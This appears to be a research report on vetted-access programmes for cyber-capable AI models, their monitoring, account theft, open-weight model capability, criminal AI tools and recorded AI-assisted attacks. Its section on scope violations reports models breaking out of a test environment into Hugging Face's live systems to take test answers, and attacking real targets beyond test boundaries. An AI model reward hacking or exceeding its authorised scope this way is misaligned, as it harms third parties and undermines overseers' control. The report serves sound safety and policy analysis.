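Vetted access is meant to separate authorised testers from criminals before either sends a request. The developer checks who applicants are and what they work on, gives approved applicants a model that refuses fewer requests, and monitors how they use it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

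### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. As the blogger Willison (2026) described it, individuals could submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed, to face fewer obstacles when using OpenAI's models for security work. A small set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI said it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves, and users in the top tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber. Willison pointed out that the best tools still required a separate application, despite OpenAI's emphasis on self-service.

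At that point OpenAI expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for the broad release of more powerful general-purpose models. It expected models trained for security work and made more permissive to need tighter control.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme as Daybreak, with the Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI listed its controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations (formal statements by the applicant). From 1 September, every individual account also needed a hardware security key, a small device required at login so that a stolen password is not enough. The first customers for GPT-5.6-Cyber were mostly large firms. The Hacker News (2026) names Accenture, Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and PwC among them.

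According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company applies for access and Persona verifies the business's identity. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides which tier and models the company may use. After approval, refusals don't decrease until the company's administrators switch on access for particular staff or projects. Red customers must also enforce single sign-on, which lets an employer manage its staff's logins centrally. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and by default it accepts requests from a customer's software only from internet addresses on an approved list.

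Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI warns that a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. Approved customers may work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but they may not resell access or pass it on to their own customers.

These limits loosen fairly quickly once a model is out. According to Shao, GPT-6 Cyber went first to a few approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. But on the day of release, OpenAI said that all Red customers would get it over the coming weeks, as Riley reports, and that it was opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole Red tier.

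### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several others would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

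In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among the new members. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It therefore seems to have given a lot of weight to the potential damage from a break-in when choosing members.

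On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. An organisation applies once, describes its security work and attests to its security controls. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company will place the organisation in the highest tier it qualifies for and aims to reply within seven business days. Individuals can get only Defense Access. Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access, the top tier, and keep their approval for current models.

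Anthropic also publishes reasons for turning organisations away. It may reject an organisation whose main business is not cyber defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. It considers whether someone could divert the model to other uses and whether an authority could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

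A security firm that wants to use the models on its clients' systems must apply separately for each service. Its own staff must operate the model, and clients receive only finished work, such as a report or corrected code. A small company with no security team could therefore benefit without applying.

Google took a similar approach in late September, when it launched Gemini 4 Argon. Riley reports that vetted defenders got the model first.

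### General-purpose models behind the same gate

The Anthropic models in these programmes, including Mythos, are all general-purpose. OpenAI has both general-purpose and specialised models, and its rules for the two are now much more alike than they were in April.

| OpenAI models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
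| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception covers Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. Everyone else needs the same access tier to get fewer refusals from Astra as to use GPT-5.6-Cyber. That appears stricter than in September, when OpenAI presented Astra's published results as reflecting the access Blue customers had. OpenAI now seems to base a model's restrictions more on its capability than on whether it had special training.

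The two models still differ in what people without approval can do. Anyone with an ordinary account that includes Astra can try to get past its safeguards, but they can't send requests to GPT-6 Cyber. For most attackers, Astra is therefore easier to reach, and it is roughly as skilled. Someone who steals a working Red account may get access to both models with fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber would then be more useful than Astra only for tasks it does better and for any requests Astra would still refuse.

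Vetted access came to cover general-purpose models because filters are imprecise. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public anyway. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed high-risk security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic was deliberately conservative, so some legitimate work was diverted too. Anthropic had in effect accepted strong but imprecise filters, and it offered vetted access to some of the defenders whose work they blocked.

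### Monitoring, and how access ends

Customers are vetted when they apply, but their staff and intentions can change afterwards, so both companies also monitor how approved customers use the models.

Anthropic requires most customers in its programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. By default, people review the warnings from its automated systems. Organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without any retention, which leaves reviewers little to examine. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support human review, and Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with an exemption. Anthropic plans to replace the exemptions with a system in which eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control.

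OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models where it couldn't see how they were used, especially on other companies' platforms. It now handles requests for zero data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Software projects with zero data retention generally need an additional arrangement, Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

Monitoring is probably hardest in the top access tiers. Every customer there has a reason to ask for exploits, so asking for one is weak evidence of misuse. An unusual target would be stronger evidence, but the developer often can't tell whether the target's owner has permitted the attack.

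OpenAI also monitors ordinary users of Astra. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt it, even when the task is unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the flagged action, but in a customer's own software the task stops.

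Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw any access it has approved. Under Defense Access, the access keys used by customers' software expire every seven days, and customers must stop using such keys altogether by 15 December. OpenAI also ends access by retiring old models. It offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to customers who already have it, and will remove the preview version from its API on 1 February 2027.

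### Stolen accounts, insiders and stolen weights

Unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes them as a small group that communicated on a private Discord channel and got in through a contractor's environment. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

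Bloomberg found that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story ran in April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

This group bypassed customer vetting by going through a supplier, so stricter checks on applicants would not have stopped it. The lack of known harm seems to have depended on the group's choices, and a criminal gang with the same access might have chosen differently.

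Most of the newer conditions protect customers' accounts. A hardware key makes a stolen password much less useful, single sign-on lets an employer shut out someone who leaves, and a list of approved internet addresses limits where a stolen access key can be used. None of these stops an approved employee at an approved address from acting dishonestly. Because the top tiers are open only to organisations, the developer also relies on each customer's judgement of its own staff.

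Even very good vetting lets through some people who would misuse the model once a programme is large. Suppose 10,000 people have access and one in a thousand would misuse it. If monitoring catches eight of those ten people before they do damage, two remain. This is far better than open release, but two people with a very capable model might still do a great deal of harm.

Theft of a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, would be worse, because the thief could run the model unmonitored and the developer could not withdraw it. Campus Technology lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints among the protections OpenAI added for Astra.

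Stealing the weights of a specialised model would save a thief some work, because its developer has already trained it to refuse less. But the filters around a general-purpose model wouldn't apply to a stolen copy, and OpenAI researchers removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals by fine-tuning it. So Astra would be almost as valuable as GPT-6 Cyber to a well-resourced thief.

### Scope violations and the Hugging Face breach

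In July 2026, OpenAI ran the exploit-writing test ExploitGym without its usual filters to find out how much its models could do. OpenAI reports that the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems, where they took the test's solutions from a database. It believes they were entirely focused on solving the test. OpenAI later concluded that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach, and it paused some training while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, according to Fried.

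Two outside testers had smaller incidents the same month, and OpenAI (2026) described them in August. One tester, AISI, had deliberately given models internet access during a test on simulated networks, but hadn't told them exactly how they could use it. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's boundaries. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others another company's models. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

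In the other incident, Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into that website. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards, and OpenAI began to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and monitoring.

Scope violations are a different danger from misuse, in which the model does what a malicious user wants. Nobody wanted the attacks in these incidents, and the people running the models were the developer's own staff and professional testers, whom any vetting programme would have approved. Vetting may increase the danger of scope violations, because approved users run models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged this in August and encouraged Daybreak customers to use a mode in Codex that reviews risky actions before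 they run.

OpenAI's ExploitGym Honeypot test, which draws on the July breach, includes easily attacked decoys. Any attack on a decoy counts as a scope violation. Without deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber violated scope in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. GPT-6 Cyber had no violations with the instructions, and OpenAI reported a rate of 0% for GPT-6 Astra even without them.

The improvement from one specialised model to the next is large, from about one run in 18 to one in 1,400. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the new model to be more cautious about what the user intends and less prone to reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a good score by a route the task's designers didn't want, which fairly describes what happened in July.

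The gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra is too small to rank them. A rate of 0.07% implies at least about 1,300 runs, and if Astra had no violations in that many runs, its true rate could still be about 0.2%. Even 0.07% is not negligible for a model that people run many times. If real work had as many easy targets as the test, a team making 1,000 runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation.

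A good result on this test may not carry over to other situations either. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found scope violations by Astra. The 0% is therefore best read as a result for one kind of temptation, which OpenAI knew about and had good reason to train against.

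### The case for restricted release

Supporters of vetting argue that if defenders get a strong model months before attackers get anything similar, they can find and fix the flaws that attackers would have used. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that Glasswing's partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

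Defenders used the time to find those 10,000 serious flaws, but each flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Defenders might also have found some of them with public models. Even so, finding so many probably improved security at least somewhat, and I know of no comparable benefit from giving attackers the model on the same day.

### Who gets left out

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, agrees that a head start is valuable but objects that it goes to companies that can afford demanding contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers have no such budgets but will still have to deal with whatever automated tools find in their code.

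The rules partly support this. A volunteer who applies alone can't get access to Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers, even if many people use their software. Both companies offer other kinds of help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, which would pay for about 29 searches at the price of OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel.

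Credits pay for a model's work, but many projects may have a greater need for people to check the results. The fund will support patching and tools that other projects can reuse, according to SecurityWeek, but Anthropic is starting with a small number of larger grants. Most small projects will have to wait or benefit indirectly.

### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

A second objection is that the developers decide who gets access. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that access to models had become a competitive advantage for security firms. A firm that is refused can therefore lose business as well as protection. Selective access also lets developers sell their most powerful models while keeping them from the public.

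OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria. Its current criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is largely a matter of judgement. Anthropic's published reasons for rejection are more specific, but they also depend on the company's own assessment. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might eventually be best suited to run large security projects of this kind.

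For now, the US government has a part in Anthropic's decisions about access. Anthropic works with it to review every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth and to extend eligibility inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also mentions that export controls on the earlier Mythos 5 had been lifted and that the company had restored access for a set of US organisations. The controls had apparently interrupted some defenders' use of the model. OpenAI describes Daybreak approval as its own decision and has a separate application for governments that want to be customers.

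Government involvement answers part of the complaint about private power, but it may leave hospitals and electricity companies outside the United States partly dependent on a foreign government's view of them for access to the strongest defensive tools.

### How much time vetting buys

Neither side of this debate expects the restrictions to hold for long. Anthropic itself wrote in June that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber skills were "around the corner", and that it wanted Glasswing to push institutions to prepare for them. The objection that vetting only gains time is therefore correct, but that time is useful if defenders spend it fixing software. It helps maintainers much less if they lack both access to the model and the time to act on what it finds.

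Restricting the less guarded form of Astra probably delays misuse longer than restricting GPT-6 Cyber, because it keeps most of the same skill from anyone who can't defeat Astra's safeguards.

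## Open-weight models, criminal tools and recorded attacks

An attacker who can't get approval for a restricted model can download an open-weight model, use a general-purpose model such as Claude through an ordinary or stolen account, or buy one of the "hacking AIs" advertised on criminal forums. Whichever of these works best for the attacker is the baseline against which to compare a specialised model.

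### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. AISI matched each open-weight model to the closed models with the most similar performance, then counted the months between their release dates. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

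AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The 4-to-7-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag.

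In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes the longer lag as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on tests while lacking some of the general ability of closed ones. AISI is more cautious because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and because a model that stalls partway through a network may lack either enough hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a separate study, put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind, which is within the span of AISI's estimates.

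Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
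| ExploitBench, attacker's own code runs | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it. But on average it completed only as many steps as Opus 4.6, a model from February. The lag is therefore about three months based on its best run, or five based on its typical run.

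The difference in exploit development can't be expressed as a lag in months. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench from earlier stages of the work, but never reached the last stage, where the attacker's own code runs on the target. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar result on FrontierCyber, where Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solves. This is only mildly reassuring, because the ability to complete an exploit can appear quickly, as it did on ExploitBench between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

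Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal who wants to try simple attacks on thousands of companies may care more about price than about the lag.

### Why a shorter lag lowers one risk and raises another

Suppose a restricted specialised model succeeds in 50% of attacks of a certain kind and the best open-weight model succeeds in 20%. Stealing access to the specialised model would raise an attacker's success rate by 30 percentage points. If a new open-weight model then reached 40%, stolen access would add only 10 points. The specialised model's marginal risk would have fallen by two thirds without any change to the model, but attackers who downloaded the new open-weight model would succeed twice as often as they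 could with the previous best one.

A shorter lag also makes vetting less effective. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of equal skill would appear between March and June 2027. After that, vetting would keep little from attackers but would still inconvenience defenders. Outsiders could shorten the lag by fine-tuning an open-weight model themselves.

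Those dates are less certain than they appear. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, because GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models that came before those two.

The lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. If the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of 4 to 7 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long. For someone deciding how much a stolen specialised model would add, the difference in ability matters more than the lag in months.

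### Forescout's test in 2025

In early 2025, none of these alternatives was much use for writing exploits. Between February and April, the security firm Forescout tested more than 50 models that an opportunistic attacker might try. It asked them to find a flaw in each of two short pieces of code, then write an easy exploit and a harder one. The table counts only full successes.

| Group | Models tested | First flaw | Second flaw | Easy exploit | Harder exploit |
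|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Underground | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Commercial | 17 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

Forescout reported a 93% failure rate on the harder exploit, but that figure includes all 44 models, many of which never attempted it because they had failed the easy one. The three models that succeeded needed a good deal of help from the researcher.

The zeros for open-source models are misleading because that group contained only compressed models that Forescout could run on its own equipment. Forescout counted DeepSeek V3 and R1 as commercial because it used them online, although anyone can download their weights. V3 was one of the three models that wrote the harder exploit, so a strong open-weight model could already match the best closed ones on this task in 2025, but the attacker needed access to a large enough computer to run it.

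Of the five commercial services sold as hacking tools, one wrote the easy exploit and none wrote the harder one. Of the 12 general-purpose services, eight wrote the easy exploit and three wrote the harder one. Forescout nevertheless concluded that fine-tuned models did better than general-purpose models with similar characteristics. Both findings can be true, because security training can improve a weak model without making it as good as a much stronger general-purpose one.

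### Newer tests of open-weight models

Forescout repeated the four tasks in 2026 with eight newer models, which now worked as agents without a researcher's help. All eight found both flaws, and four wrote the easy exploit. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 wrote the harder one. GPT-5.3-Codex refused to write either.

The tasks came from public collections, so some models may have seen the answers in training. In its other, harder test, Forescout asked the models to find serious flaws in an old version of OpenNDS, real software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Opus 4.6 found a serious flaw in three of its five runs, including one that Forescout's own analysts had missed. DeepSeek v3.2 succeeded in one of five runs. The other four open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, which had tied with Opus on the puzzles, reported only flaws that didn't exist or that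 nobody could exploit.

Smaller models, which an attacker can run without renting a data centre, are good at simple attacks. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) ran six of them 100 times on each of eight challenges in a deliberately flawed practice web shop. Each model passed between 85.4% and 98.5% of its runs, more than the 60% to 70% McGrath had expected. But every model failed every time on attacks that required a consistent plan over ten or more steps.

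The high scores partly reflect familiarity, since all six models already knew the practice shop, and on one challenge they nearly always passed by bypassing the intended problem. The results on long attacks, however, may understate the models' ability. McGrath gave the models two basic tools and no way to keep notes, and suspects that this caused many of the failures.

So the baseline depends heavily on the target. An attacker can exploit a common flaw in a neglected website with a small model on their own machine. An attacker using Kimi K3 might occasionally get across a weakly defended company network. Neither attacker would have been likely to succeed against an up-to-date browser in July 2026. A restricted model such as GPT-6 Cyber or Astra would add the most against that kind of target.

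### What criminals were buying

The underground products in Forescout's 2025 test did better than the open-source models because several of the products were commercial models under another name. One bot called WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok, another on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a third on GPT-4o. A DarkGPT bot used Google's Gemini, and WeaponisedGPT used GPT-4 Turbo. A different DarkGPT bot refused to write an exploit despite being sold as unrestricted, which would make sense if it also ran on a commercial model.

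A seller can make such a product by giving a general-purpose model new instructions and charging for access. The buyer may get fewer refusals and doesn't need an account with the AI company, but the model is no more skilled. Many buyers got something worse than the original model, because the chat apps cut off long messages and some bots didn't retain earlier messages. Other buyers got nothing. Of the 23 products Forescout collected, seven appeared to be abandoned, including some that had offered "lifetime access" for up to $300.

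Xanthorox, a more expensive product, was similar. Its seller advertised a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" and quoted Forescout $8,000 a year for one subscription. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google closed the accounts it had identified, which it could do only because Xanthorox was not self-hosted. Buyers were therefore more exposed than they would have been with a self-hosted open-weight model.

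More broadly, Google found that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones, so the word "specialised" in an advertisement isn't evidence of specialised training. A Grok bot called WormGPT carries the same risk as Grok, plus whatever the seller's instructions and the buyer's anonymity add.

Attackers can also adapt a model to security work without training it. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes hackers experimenting with a reference library for Claude drawn from more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases. Unlike simply renaming a model, adding such a library might make it more skilled at hacking, though how much is unclear. This setup fits none of the usual categories because the model itself stays general-purpose.

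By 2026, criminals seemed to share the researchers' view of these products. Forescout found that advertisements for unrestricted underground models had nearly disappeared from the forums it followed. When newcomers asked for WormGPT, others often told them that such projects were dead and that commercial or open-weight models were better. Claude had been a favourite since mid-2025, while newer ChatGPT models had become less popular because they refused more. Google reported in November 2025 that the underground market for AI tools was maturing, which seems to conflict with Forescout's finding. The two reports may describe different products, since a phishing kit that calls a commercial model is an AI tool but not a hacking model.

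Part of the criminal trade in AI tools has moved to selling access to mainstream models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The keys appeal to buyers because the models are good.

### Recorded attacks

The best-known AI-assisted attack is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and calls GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude, a general-purpose model, to automate 80% to 90% of the operation, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state and reported that they broke into a small number of their roughly 30 targets.

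A case from June 2026 involved much less skill. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS obtained his files and found that he often gave only vague instructions and left the models to work out the technical steps. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. His requests resembled those of an authorised tester, and Uren concludes that nobody could have told the difference without knowing more about him.

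Uren argues that the same man could now manage without a closed model by running Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. AISI's results support a weaker claim. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, even on a simulated network, but it is a leading open-weight model, and McGrath's small local models failed at long attacks. For break-ins like these, the best open-weight models are probably good enough to replace closed ones, and a specialised model would add little.

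State-backed hackers have mostly used AI for routine tasks. In its February report, Google described groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix their code. One Chinese group used it several days a week, though Gemini refused its requests for prohibited tools. Google had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" from such groups at that point.

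Three months later, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a hacker had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the software's maker, and may have stopped the attack before it began. Google inferred that an AI was involved from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The model is unknown, though Google doesn't think it was Gemini. The exploit was less powerful than the word "zero-day" suggests, because it let an attacker skip the second step of a login only if they already had a valid password.

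Later cases involved more automation. CyberInsider reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a thief used an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions to build and launch a large campaign to steal login details in less than six hours. In November, Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Their system, exploit_agent, succeeded on its own but left many traces, which is consistent with the models' weak evasion scores in Irregular's tests.

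Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that hackers now use teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage attacks. Software that coordinates agents can make a general-purpose model more dangerous without changing the model, so some of the apparent gain from better models may come from better tools around them.

### Specialised models in the record

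The models named in these accounts are all general-purpose, and none is a vetted specialised model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. The closest case is the unauthorised use in April of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted but general-purpose model, and no attacks were reported in that case.

This is weak evidence that vetting has worked so far. OpenAI released its first specialised model only in April 2026 and gave it to few people, while hundreds of millions could use ChatGPT. Even if specialised models were more dangerous per user, most of the few known cases would still involve general-purpose models. Misuse by an approved customer might also take a long time to be discovered.

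### What the companies can see

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell AI models, which have the clearest view of activity on their own services. Anthropic and Google can read suspicious conversations with Claude and Gemini, respectively. Google also investigates break-ins for clients and learns of some attacks that used other models this way. When a hacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no company logs the conversations, and the victim usually sees the attack but not which model was used.

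The effect on the record could be large. Suppose there were 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight models, and investigators identified the model in 30 of the closed-model attacks and 2 of the open-weight ones. Closed models would then account for 94% of the attacks where the model was identified, but only half of all attacks.

Careless attackers are also over-represented in the recorded cases. OALABS could study the man in Addis Ababa only because it had a copy of his working files, and he had edited his own CV on the same server. Google recognised the AI-written zero-day partly by its chatty comments, which a more careful criminal would have deleted.

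Still, closed models probably appear so often in recorded attacks partly because attackers preferred them, not only because their developers monitor use. Forescout found people recommending Claude to one another on criminal forums, and its tests found closed models better at the harder tasks. Attackers therefore had good reason to prefer closed models in 2025 and early 2026. As open-weight models catch up, that reason weakens, and more of the misuse will move to models that developers can't monitor.

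A count of attacks that involved AI is a poor measure of the risk AI adds. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity’* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat team, in its title. If Hultquist is right, nearly every new break-in will soon count as AI-assisted, including the many that would have happened without AI.

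## From test scores to expected harm

GPT-6 Cyber scores about 6 percentage points higher than Astra on ExploitGym, but we can't work out from that lead alone how many more companies will suffer a break-in. That depends largely on what was limiting attackers before and whether they would use the new model. Some researchers study the problem by running trials in which people attempt attacks with and without AI, and others build risk models that turn test scores into estimated losses.

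### Why a higher score need not mean more harm

The best-known objection to treating test scores as a measure of risk comes from *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025). A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will cause harm and how severe that harm will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some evidence about frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works reliably. But it leaves out everything else that affects whether attackers use the tool, and it doesn't measure damage.

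Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. Different attackers value different advantages; criminals who want money care about cost, for example, while beginners care most about ease of use. The damage depends on how capable and how malicious the adopters are, whether the tool makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it enables attacks by people who could not have carried one out before.

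Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write such messages cheaply and fluently and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023, then fell suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the scammers.

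Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure a quality these scammers don't want.

The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they look. A count of attacks would not show whether each message had become more effective, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology.

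Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during a break-in, worded to sound innocent. The models answered between 90% and 99% of the questions, and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate because the answers mostly helped people with some technical knowledge do familiar things faster. In their view, this help did not enable a complete beginner to carry out a whole attack.

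### What later events have changed

The judgement about beginners now looks wrong. The man in Addis Ababa often gave general-purpose models only vague instructions, yet he broke into at least 14 companies. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had also pointed out that AI agents needed custom software that took great skill to build. A year later, people could install a ready-made agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

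They had listed developments that would make them more concerned, including a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training. Kimi K3 comes close to that description. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or attacks during tests. Google's reports on criminals and state-backed groups also suggest that the slow adoption of 2023 is a poor guide to the present.

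None of this refutes the argument that a score is only one input to an estimate of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now similarly advises AI companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques and the likely damage, and to look for the bottlenecks where a model's help would matter most.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the counterargument that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous. Events in 2026 give this some support. Models first completed AISI's simulated company network in April, seven months before Google reported a fully automated attack. The test result was a useful warning of the kind of attack to expect, but not of how many attacks there would be or what they would cost.

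### The RAND trial

The most direct evidence about people comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges. They ranged from novices to technical people, some with a security background, but none had the skill of an expert attacker. Half had access to AI, and the other half formed control groups without it.

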